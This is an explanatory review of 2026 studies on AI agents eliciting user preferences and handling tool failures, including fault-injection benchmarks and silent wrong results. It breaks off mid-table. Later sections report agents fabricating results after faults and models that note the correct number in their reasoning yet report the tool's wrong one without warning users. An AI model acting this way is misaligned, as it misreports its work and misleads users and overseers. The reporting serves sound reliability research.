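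Kim and colleagues found something similar when they prompted two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B showed concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training worked better than prompting. When Kim and colleagues rewarded models for each preference the user discovered, discovery improved by about 10% over the best alternative and conversations were about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied with the trained model and finished sooner.

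### What the user has to learn

Whether an agent should ask, show or explain depends on what the user already knows. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction economists have used since the 1970s. A buyer can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, when asked. For an *experience feature*, such as a neckline, the buyer may need to see examples. For a *credence feature*, such as viscose or lyocell fabric, they need an explanation.

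To check that people differ in this way, the researchers asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or request examples or an explanation. Every participant requested help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Different people often needed different help with the same feature. The sample was small and mostly young, and the study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether these preferences would last until the purchase.

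Saracay and colleagues then built *CoShop*, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to 100 simulated users in each category. Each user has a hidden target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. A clothes shopper starts with preferences about roughly 4 of the 37 features that matter for the target, and forms more when the agent gives the right kind of help. After up to five turns, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the run succeeds if they pick the target.

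The researchers also ran an oracle condition, in which the agent received every preference at the start, and a condition in which the user could answer any question without examples or explanations. These are the success rates for clothes:

| Model | All preferences supplied | User can answer any question | Some preferences need examples or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
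| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |

No model scored above 56% in any category with users who needed help forming their preferences. GPT-5.2's score fell 13 points when it had to ask for the preferences, and another 28 when it also had to help the user form some of them. The score of gpt-oss-120b fell 47 points when it had to ask, which left less room to fall further.

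The oracle is less useful for films and books. Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded its context limit (the amount of text it can process) in 96 of 100 runs in each category, and GPT-4.1-mini often kept searching without finishing. For books, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 17% of the time when it had every preference and 83% when it had to ask for them, so its oracle score does not show how well it could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not have these problems. Averaged over the three categories, it scored 94.3% with all preferences supplied, about 51% when the user could answer any question and 27.6% when the user needed help.

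#### Is product search to blame?

Given its oracle score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably didn't fail because of poor product search. No model helped users form more than 54% of their preferences on average in any category. As a result, the agent searches with incomplete information, and the user can't tell which recommendation is best. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but users chose it only 56% of the time.

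Saracay and colleagues reran the final choice with complete product descriptions and a user who had every preference. For all five models, these fully informed users picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. But informing the user this late can't recover most of the loss. For clothes recommended by GPT-5.2, it could add at most 9 points, because the target was missing from 35% of the recommendation lists.

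Better descriptions during the conversation helped more. When the researchers replaced the agent's product descriptions with ones that listed every feature, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper would probably learn less from such a list than the simulated user, which can form a preference after a single mention of a feature, even in a list of dozens.

The agents' instructions described the three kinds of feature and recommended explaining unfamiliar ones, but no model gave an explanation that the simulator counted. GPT-5.2 instead used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the user had already said, and it ended 37% of conversations after two turns. The scoring may partly account for the lack of explanations, because agents had instructions to keep messages brief, but the simulator counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph long.

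Other parts of the simulation are also crude. It infers what a user needs help with from past purchases, so a book's author is a credence feature for every reader in the test. An agent would have to explain the author at length before the reader could have a preference. The success rate counts a near miss as a failure. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 92 out of 100 for clothes, compared with 68 for a random choice from a basic search.

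In Saracay and colleagues' study, the hidden target determines every user preference in advance, although the paper describes users as constructing their preferences. In Kim and colleagues' terms, these users discover their preferences. Because the preferences are already fixed, the oracle condition is possible, but the 94.3% doesn't show how well an agent would serve someone whose preferences had not yet formed.

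### When users change their minds

Both models of discovery assume that users never abandon a preference. Most tests of agents also keep the user's goal fixed, as *AgentChangeBench* (2025) points out.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested what happens when details change within a conversation. The researchers took tasks with known answers and wrote a history for each one. For example, a user who wants a restaurant in Brooklyn might start by asking for one in New York. In the main test, the user adds a detail twice, revises a detail twice and switches to a related task twice. The last message completes the original request, so the original answer is still correct, and a model that tracked every change would have all the information it needed.

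When users revised details, added new ones or changed the task, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school-level maths and from 86% to 80% on software problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points on maths but only 2 on software. Three other models fell to zero on the software problems, but Tack and colleagues found that several agents had used up their allowance of tool calls, so those zeros don't measure how well the models understood the user. These results combine all three kinds of change, but in separate maths tests with four models, more changes of any one kind lowered accuracy, so revisions do some harm on their own.

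#### Preferences that change between conversations

A preference can also go out of date between conversations. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this with 250 simulated users, who each talk to a chat assistant over 10 to 14 sessions. One of them, Beverley, normally books three-star hotels, so her preference for them is *established*. While planning a reunion, she writes that they "might push the boat out a bit" but haven't decided, which makes the preference *uncertain*. The hidden script then raises her preference to four stars, and it counts as *revised* until she states it, when it becomes established again.

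The researchers distinguished five ways an assistant can reply: act on the old preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or acknowledge a change. They asked people which replies they preferred and used the answers to decide which were acceptable. They then tested eight models by having them write a reply and by having them choose one of four replies, two of which were acceptable.

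| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply that acts on it | Acceptable replies when models write their own | Acceptable replies when models choose from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 47.9% | 83.5% |

When a user has revised a preference, four of the five approaches are acceptable, all except acting on the old preference. Choosing an approach at random would therefore be right 80% of the time. The models did much worse, and mostly kept acting on what they remembered. The best model, GPT-5.4, gave acceptable replies 68% of the time for revised preferences and 62% for uncertain ones.

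Many replies combined approaches, for example recommending a three-star hotel and then asking whether the user wanted something better. Dey and colleagues scored only the dominant approach in each reply. When they instead accepted any reply that contained an acceptable approach, the models still scored only 49% for uncertain preferences and 57% for revised ones, compared with 90% for established ones.

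Some of these failures may be excusable. Dey and colleagues describe revised preferences as explicitly changed, but they label a preference as revised before the user has stated the new value, and the script can include only very faint signs of a change. In the session where Beverley's preference counts as revised, her message asks only for a checklist and timeline for the reunion. Still, human annotators chose an acceptable reply from the four options 92% of the time, so the conversations usually contained enough information to do so.

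Giving the models an oracle summary of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised made surprisingly little difference to their scores. The summary didn't say what a revised preference had changed to, but an assistant that knows a preference has changed can at least ask about it. When told which approach to take, the models followed the instruction 95% of the time. They could write suitable replies but didn't do so without that instruction, even when they had the information that called for them.

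Training narrowed this gap in four small open-weight models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised their share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, which approach the model was about to take. Adding a reward for when the prediction matched what people preferred in that situation raised the share to 65.5%.

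## How do agents respond when a tool fails with an error?

The services behind an agent's tools sometimes time out, refuse requests when busy, or go down for hours. The agent usually gets an error message, which makes the failure *explicit*. (A tool can also return a wrong result without any error, which is a harder problem.) Agents recover fairly well from explicit failures when trying again is enough, but they do much worse when the failure lasts and they have to find another way to finish the task.

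### Breaking a tool on purpose

Researchers can't wait for real services to fail, because every agent would then face different failures. They use *fault injection* instead, which means making a tool fail deliberately during a test. It takes four steps:

1. **Add a layer between the agent and the tool.** When the agent calls the flight search, the layer receives the call first. It either passes the call on or returns an error.
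2. **Write a schedule of faults.** A random schedule might make each call fail with a probability of 20%. A fixed one might make the first flight search time out.
3. **Run the same tasks without faults.** Some runs would have failed anyway, so the score with faults means little on its own.
4. **Measure recovery.** The two scores can be compared as a loss in percentage points or as the share of its successes that the agent keeps.

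Both comparisons include runs in which the agent never encountered a fault. A *recovery rate* is the share of the runs in which the agent encountered a fault that it got past, even if it later failed for another reason.

### When does trying again help?

Small error rates add up quickly in long tasks. If each call fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that twenty calls all succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent retries each failed call once, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance that all twenty calls succeed rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

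Retrying works only for *transient* faults, which go away on their own. A *persistent* fault lasts for the whole run, so every retry fails. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of a persistent fault and an 8% chance of a transient one.

| Retries per failed call | All 20 calls succeed, every fault transient | All 20 calls succeed, a fifth of faults persistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 82% | 57% |
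| 2 | 98% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

The agent therefore has to work out whether the fault is temporary or persistent. Each failed retry makes a persistent fault more likely. In this example, the chance is 20% after the first failure, 71% after one failed retry and 96% after two, so a third retry is nearly always a waste. The error message can also help. A "too many requests" error will probably clear after a short wait, but "access forbidden" probably won't. A time-out could be either kind.

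A persistent fault is still *recoverable* if the agent can complete the task another way, such as with a second flight search tool. Otherwise, the fault is *unrecoverable*, and the agent should tell the user or hand the task to a person.

### A test that most agents pass

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with verified answers and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, running code or reading files. Their injector selects 20% of calls for a fault and then draws one of seven types:

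| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Time-out | 30% |
| Internal server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Unreadable response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

Rabanser and colleagues define *fault robustness* as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Rewording the instructions reduced many models' performance more than faults did. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle real technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to superficial changes in wording.

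The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the injector itself recovers from most faults. The written description attributes the retries to the agent, but in the pseudocode the injector retries a selected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%. Only about 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls therefore return a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, roughly four runs out of five would contain no visible fault.

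Much commercial software also retries failed calls automatically, so the result may reflect how a well-built product performs under normal conditions. But it provides little evidence of how an agent handles errors that retries don't fix.

### Tasks that remain solvable

In Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Function Calling*, errors get through much more often. The researchers built ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks on everyday topics such as shopping, household finance and public services. Most tasks need four tools, and each has a single correct answer. The researchers then added one of five hazards to each task:

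- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name.
- **Invocation error:** the agent makes a correct call, but an argument gets lost or altered on its way to the tool.
- **Execution failure:** the call arrives, but the tool times out or crashes.
- **Output drift:** the result is correct but has an unexpected form, such as a number with units attached.
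- **Cross-source conflict:** several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence.

Execution failures usually produce an error message, and so do invocation errors if the tool rejects the call. The other hazards can be harder to notice.

Every task stays solvable because the agent can retry, use another tool, convert the result or compare sources, depending on the hazard. To check this, Tian and colleagues ran a program that followed the expected recovery path and confirmed that it led to the original answer. People then reviewed the tasks. Without these checks, a low score could mean that the researchers had made the tasks impossible.

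Twelve models attempted the tasks. The table gives the percentage solved by six of them, including the best and the worst.

| Model | All hazards | Execution failure | Invocation error | Cross-source conflict | Specification drift | Output drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51.3 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 35.5 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 46.8 | 66.3 |
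| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 45.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 29.1 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 52.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 29.8 | 33.0 |

On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points higher using tools without the hazards than using tools with them, so the hazards caused much of the failure.

Longer tasks were generally harder, as expected from the retry arithmetic. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 57.7% of tasks with three tools or fewer and 46.2% of those with five or more. GPT-4o's score fell from 42.3% to 30.1%.

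#### Do agents need more effort or a better diagnosis?

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had them retry the tasks they had failed in the sample. In one condition, the agent got ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt, but no explanation of the fault. In the other, it got a hint about what was wrong with the tools.

The extra rounds raised scores by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while the hint raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini rose from 48.5% (inferred from the published ranges) to 52.0% with extra rounds and 84.0% with the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the hint. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to diagnose the problem and can usually recover once they know what has gone wrong.

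This is good evidence that extra computation alone doesn't solve the problem, but the hint may have done more than diagnose the fault. The standard instructions told agents to retry a failed tool only once unless they had a hint, so the hint may also have let them keep trying. The instructions also mention hints that require the agent to convert a value to a standard form, and these include what to do as well as what is wrong. A cleaner test would name the fault without changing the retry rule.

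The number of calls doesn't explain the scores well either. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the best score but made only 0.77 calls for each tool in the task, while GPT-4o made 0.95 and did much worse. Across the twelve models, the correlation between calls and accuracy was 0.33, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.3 to 0.76. This comparison therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit from making more calls.

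After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44–76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up in fewer than 12%. Both strong and weak models retried often, which suggests that success depends on whether retrying is the right response to the particular error.

The researchers also sorted 8,130 failed runs by behaviour. In 48.6%, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The 48.6% figure depends partly on the method, because the researchers separated the categories using the median number of calls after an error.

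Models also differ greatly in how often they persist without success and how often they give up early. GPT-4o kept going without success in 47% of tasks and abandoned 7% early, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite kept going without success in 14% and abandoned 28% early. Poor recovery is more common overall, but the best model in the test might well have benefited from more persistence.

### Finding another route

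In *When Tools Fail* (2026), Zhu, Ma and colleagues directly separated transient from persistent faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks in four equal groups. In the first group, the tools form a single chain with no alternatives. In the second, a failed tool has a direct substitute. The third offers several alternative sequences of tools, and the fourth combines several such choices in one task.

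The fault schedule is fixed, but an agent can't avoid a fault by starting with a different tool. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others keep working. A transient fault affects only that first call, while a persistent fault (labeled "permanent" in the study) disables the tool for the rest of the run.

They tested nine models with ordinary instructions and with instructions that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. These are the success rates, in percent, for five models when the tool returned an explicit error:

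| Model | No fault | Transient fault | Transient fault, with warning | Permanent fault | Permanent fault, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 | 75.50 | 27.00 | 39.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 65.25 | 30.00 | 42.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 | 71.25 | 34.75 | 46.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 | 44.25 | 22.75 | 25.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 | 42.25 | 48.75 | 18.75 | 24.00 |

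DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than 2 points to transient faults, where a retry was enough, but 35 to permanent faults, where the tool stayed broken. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to transient faults, and a warning to expect failures recovered nearly all of them, so it evidently could retry but often didn't without the warning. The warning recovered much less of what it lost to permanent faults.

Recovery rates show the same difference. With the warning, agents recovered from 81% of transient faults on average but only 38% of permanent ones. Because single-chain tasks have no alternative route, Zhu and colleagues count a sensible decision to stop as a recovery from a permanent fault in those tasks.

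The warning's added guidance may have helped Qwen3.5-397B with the tasks in general, not just with handling faults. The model did better with a transient fault and a warning (48.75%) than with no fault and ordinary instructions (42.00%). Running the fault-free tasks with the same warning would show how much the guidance helps when there are no faults.

Averaged over all fault types, agents did best on tasks with one direct substitute. They did worse when there was no alternative or when they had to choose among longer alternative routes. The tasks with longer routes also take more steps, averaging 11 in the fourth group compared with about 6 in the second, so the number of choices isn't the only reason for the drop.

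#### Do larger models recover better?

The study also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by about 18 points, while the recovery rate rose by only about 5. The researchers conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task completion and needs its own training.

The comparison doesn't support such a precise ratio. The recovery rate includes silent faults, which nearly all models handled badly, and this limits its growth. The six models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 397-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% without faults, barely more than the 35-billion-parameter model's 41.5%. The 18-point trend therefore comes largely from differences between developers.

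### Retry, switch or hand over?

A random schedule of faults can reward luck. An agent that always retries looks skilful if the fault happens to disappear, while one that sensibly tries another tool can fail because that tool breaks too. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, therefore fix in advance what recovery requires. They add faults to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench, in three scenarios:

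- **The original path works.** Faults come and go, but no tool is blocked for good.
- **Only an alternative works.** One tool stays blocked, and the agent has to switch to another. For example, it may have to look up a product by name because the search by product number is down.
- **Nothing works.** Every route to completing the task stays blocked, so the agent should hand over to a person.

On top of any blocked tools, each call to a working tool has a 40% chance of a random fault. About two thirds of these faults return an explicit error, and the rest silently alter the result. A run has at most five random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool.

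Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, using only the first two scenarios. Faults lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The table gives success rates in percent, first without faults and then with them.

| Model | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench telecom | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 → 15.8 | 21.1 → 19.3 | 31.5 → 13.5 |
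| Qwen3-235B | 57.9 → 42.1 | 36.8 → 25.4 | 59.5 → 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5 → 29.8 | 89.5 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 38.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9 → 56.1 | 91.2 → 71.1 | 81.5 → 54.5 |

An agent that scores well when its tools work may still recover poorly when they fail. On the retail tasks, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored about 4 points apart when the tools worked, but faults lowered GLM-4.7's score by 31 points and MiniMax-M2.5's by 9. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, because several task sets have only 50 to 114 tasks.

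Tools fail more often in the test than in ordinary use, but recovering from an explicit error is easier. The failed call never carries out its action, so a retry is always safe. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would check for an existing booking before retrying a booking call that had timed out.

#### Why success rate penalises a good hand-over

The third scenario is missing from these scores because the original benchmarks check whether the agent completed the task, which is impossible in that scenario. An agent that explains the problem and transfers the customer to a person scores 0, the same as one that repeats the same call until it runs out of steps or one that falsely claims to have made a refund.

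A success rate that gives no credit for handing over impossible tasks can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 75 solvable tasks and 25 impossible ones. One agent solves 60 of the solvable tasks and hands over all 25 impossible ones. Another solves 61 and never hands anything over. Their success rates are 60% and 61%, although the first agent responded correctly to 85 tasks and the second to 61.

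Scoring agents by success rate also gives them no reason to stop. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing the task has an expected score of 0.05 if it continues and 0 if it stops, and continuing looks better however small the chance becomes. If handing the task over promptly earned 0.3 of the score for completing it, the agent should stop once its chance of success fell below 30%.

Giving credit for every hand-over would create the opposite problem, since an agent could then earn credit by giving up whenever a task looked difficult. Scoring a hand-over requires knowing whether the task was still solvable, which the three scenarios establish.

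### Can agents learn to recover?

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to improve recovery. The first, *Bayesian Tool Memory*, adds notes about the tools to the agent's instructions. The notes list which tools can replace one another and give rules, such as retrying once before doing anything else and handing over only after trying the alternatives. They also include an estimate of how often a run still succeeds after a given error from a given tool. The estimate is α/(α + β), where α goes up after a successful run and β after a failed one.

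The second method is reinforcement learning. The model had the notes during training and practised first on tasks that needed only retries, then on tasks that required switching tools, and finally on some impossible tasks. It earned a full reward for completing a task efficiently and a small one for partial progress. Repeating the same call three times halved the reward, and a fourth repetition removed it. This penalty discourages endless loops but may also discourage useful retries, because a tool that has failed twice in a row from random faults always runs on the third attempt.

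The researchers trained on 937 retail tasks and tested on 402 others. These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Set-up | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five alternative tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original tools, faults lowered the untrained model's score by 44.2 points. The notes recovered 38% of that loss, training recovered 14%, and the two together recovered 47%. Neither method noticeably changed performance without faults. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning without the notes didn't improve the score with faults, which was 23.0%, compared with 23.2% for the original model.

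After each test run, the researchers updated the estimates in the notes according to whether the benchmark had scored the run as a success, but a deployed agent often doesn't learn whether it succeeded. On the full set of tasks, the notes raised success from 23.2% to 41.6% with these updates and to 37.8% without them, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the updates. The rules and the list of alternatives mattered more than the estimates. With neutral starting estimates and no updates, the rules and list raised success to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it to 24.9%.

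The notes helped most with time-outs and server errors, where they raised success by 20 to 25 points and training then added only 4 to 6. For refused access and changes in a tool's required fields, the notes added about 12 points and training another 10 to 12. An agent can easily follow a rule to retry after a time-out, but that rule doesn't help it repair a request that the tool will keep rejecting.

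Testing at a 40% fault rate exaggerates the benefit for more reliable services. When only 5% of calls had a random fault, the original model solved 53.2% of tasks and the model with both methods solved 62.2%. Training on retail tasks helped little on other tasks. Without new notes, it raised success by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on the Berkeley benchmark. Each model was trained only once.

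It is less clear whether the model learned to stop at the right time. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for a correct hand-over because they feared that the model would learn to give up too soon. During training, the model handed over in 23.7% of runs before the impossible tasks appeared and in 33.3% afterwards. The additional hand-overs could be correct, premature, or a mix of both. Separate hand-over rates for solvable and impossible tasks would show which.

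## What happens when a tool returns a wrong result without an error?

Suppose the flight search lists a departure as nonstop, although the airline added a stop last week. The result has its usual form and comes with no error message. An agent that books this flight knows the user's preference and calls the right tool, but the traveller still gets a layover. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a *silent API failure*, a response that looks successful but doesn't answer the request. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.)

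Unlike a time-out, a wrong result returned without an error often gives the agent no reason to suspect a problem, yet the agent must suspect one before it can choose a remedy. It can check the result against its own knowledge, another source or other results from the same tool, but most such checks will find nothing wrong.

An agent may not notice that the result is wrong, or may notice and pass it on anyway. After any tool fault, including one that returns an explicit error, an agent with no usable result may also invent one. The remedy depends on which failure occurred, because telling an agent to be honest can't help if it believes the wrong result.

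### How often do agents accept a wrong result?

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools. They took correct tool results and changed only the content that mattered for the answer.

- **Web search:** the agents answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. For the German chancellor, this could be a plausible name (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
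- **Sub-agent:** a second model supplied summaries of papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim with a false one, or added a false claim to a correct summary.
- **Code executor:** the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100 for a moderate error and between 101 and 10,000 for a large one. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

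The *adoption rate* is how often the false content ends up in the agent's final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over all 14 models:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible or moderate error | Adoption, other errors | Override, plausible or moderate error |
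|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 27.3% (claim added) | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% (large error) | 33.5% |

For every tool, models adopted on average more than a third of the plausible errors. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving false search results. In a smaller search test with 90 questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible errors.

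Models were less likely to adopt a wrong result when they could easily check it themselves. They adopted 13% of wrong sums but 57% of wrong logarithms, and 15% of results with the wrong sign but 56% of wrong results with the right sign. In search, they rejected most unrelated answers, probably because many were of the wrong type, such as a number when the question asked for a person.

Errors from several tools can also combine. When six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation, they solved about 98–99% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, but only 20–26% when both returned wrong ones.

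### Is it a mistake to believe the tool?

Believing a tool is often the best policy. Suppose an agent's own answers are right 70% of the time and a tool's are right 95% of the time, independently. Out of 100 questions, on average, only the tool is right on 28.5, only the agent is right on 3.5, and both are wrong on 1.5. If their answers differ when both are wrong, they disagree on 33.5 questions, and the tool is right on 85% of those. An agent that always defers to this tool is right 95% of the time instead of 70%, but it adopts every wrong result the tool returns.

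The agents in Yang and colleagues' test couldn't know that the researchers had corrupted the results. A search result that names a different chancellor might be more recent than the model's training data. The override rate for facts that never change is therefore more informative, and it was still 54%.

In another test, on questions about long documents, agents adopted 94.7% of the errors in a sub-agent's report. But they couldn't see the documents, so they had little reason to doubt the report. Without the report, the models answered only 40% of these four-choice questions correctly, so some of the "known" answers that the agents gave up were probably lucky guesses.

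*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the opposite behaviour. In 750 tasks about subjects such as finance and medicine, the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably memorised, and the model was supposed to use the tool's value. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool but ignored its result in at most 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, did worse.

The two tests can look identical to an agent because in both, a tool returns a plausible value that differs from the one in the model's memory, and only the researchers know which is right. An agent that accepted every tool result would do well on Soni's test and terribly on Yang and colleagues'. A test has to include both correct and wrong results to measure an agent's judgment rather than its trust in tools.

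### How often do agents notice?

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and injected at most one of four faults into each run. Three of the faults gave an explicit error: a time-out, a missing tool or a rejected argument name. The fourth changed the result without giving an error, for example by moving a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

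A judge model labeled whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its input was the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, with nothing added to indicate whether there was a fault. By this measure, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one, but also in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded.

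Some of the 58.8% must therefore be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. If false alarms are equally common in both kinds of run, agents actually noticed about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44% of silent faults. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit faults. Both estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% alone runs from 46% to 71%.

#### The allowance for ordinary variation

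Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. After a silent fault, 60.4% of runs met this standard, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. This difference of about 3 points could be due to chance. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

But this measure misses much of the damage from silent faults. If an agent reads a wrong fare and merely reports it to the user, the environment doesn't change, so the run counts as recovered.

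#### Do reasoning models do better?

The study compared three pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same family. After a fault, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often. Kraishan concludes that a reasoning model was not the safer choice.

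That holds for recovery in this test, but the detection result is less certain. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. The Qwen pair also had a much larger difference than the other two pairs.

Other results suggest that reasoning helps. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted plausible errors 18–19 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), the share of runs that ended in a wrong or unsupported answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when four agents acted without first writing out their reasoning.

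### When agents notice but pass the result on

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning in runs where the agent adopted a wrong result. Qwen3-235B-Think gave the code executor's wrong number as its answer in 173 runs. Some conflict was noted in its reasoning in 96% of these runs, and the correct number appeared there in 64%, but only 12 runs included a warning to the user. Qwen3-30B-Think gave the executor's wrong number in 355 runs. The correct number appeared in its reasoning in 73% of them, and none included a warning to the user.

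The 96% figure overstates how often the model doubted the number, because the label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. But a model that writes down the correct number and then reports a different one has failed to use information it had. The system prompt may partly explain this, since it told the agents to use the executor. When the user supplied the same wrong numbers and the agents had no executor, six models adopted only 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the tool.

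Mentions of conflicts were mostly rarer in the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, but the developers release only summaries of it, which may omit some conflicts. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. Without it, the rate was 1.5%.

For three of the models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could distinguish correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly. The wrong signs may have made this easier, and the model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a classifier can read. Still, the result suggests that some models have more information about the fault than their answers show.

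### When agents invent a result

Kaynar and colleagues tested what agents tell the user after a fault. Their agents had eight tools, including a file reader, a database, a web client and a calculator, and worked on 30 multi-step tasks with known answers. The tools used real files and databases, so errors such as a refused file permission came from the operating system.

Four models completed 2,100 runs, each with one of nine fault types. A judge model compared each final answer with the true one and labelled it *correct*, *fabricated* (a wrong or unsupported claim) or an *honest failure* (no result, or a report that the data was unavailable).

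| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
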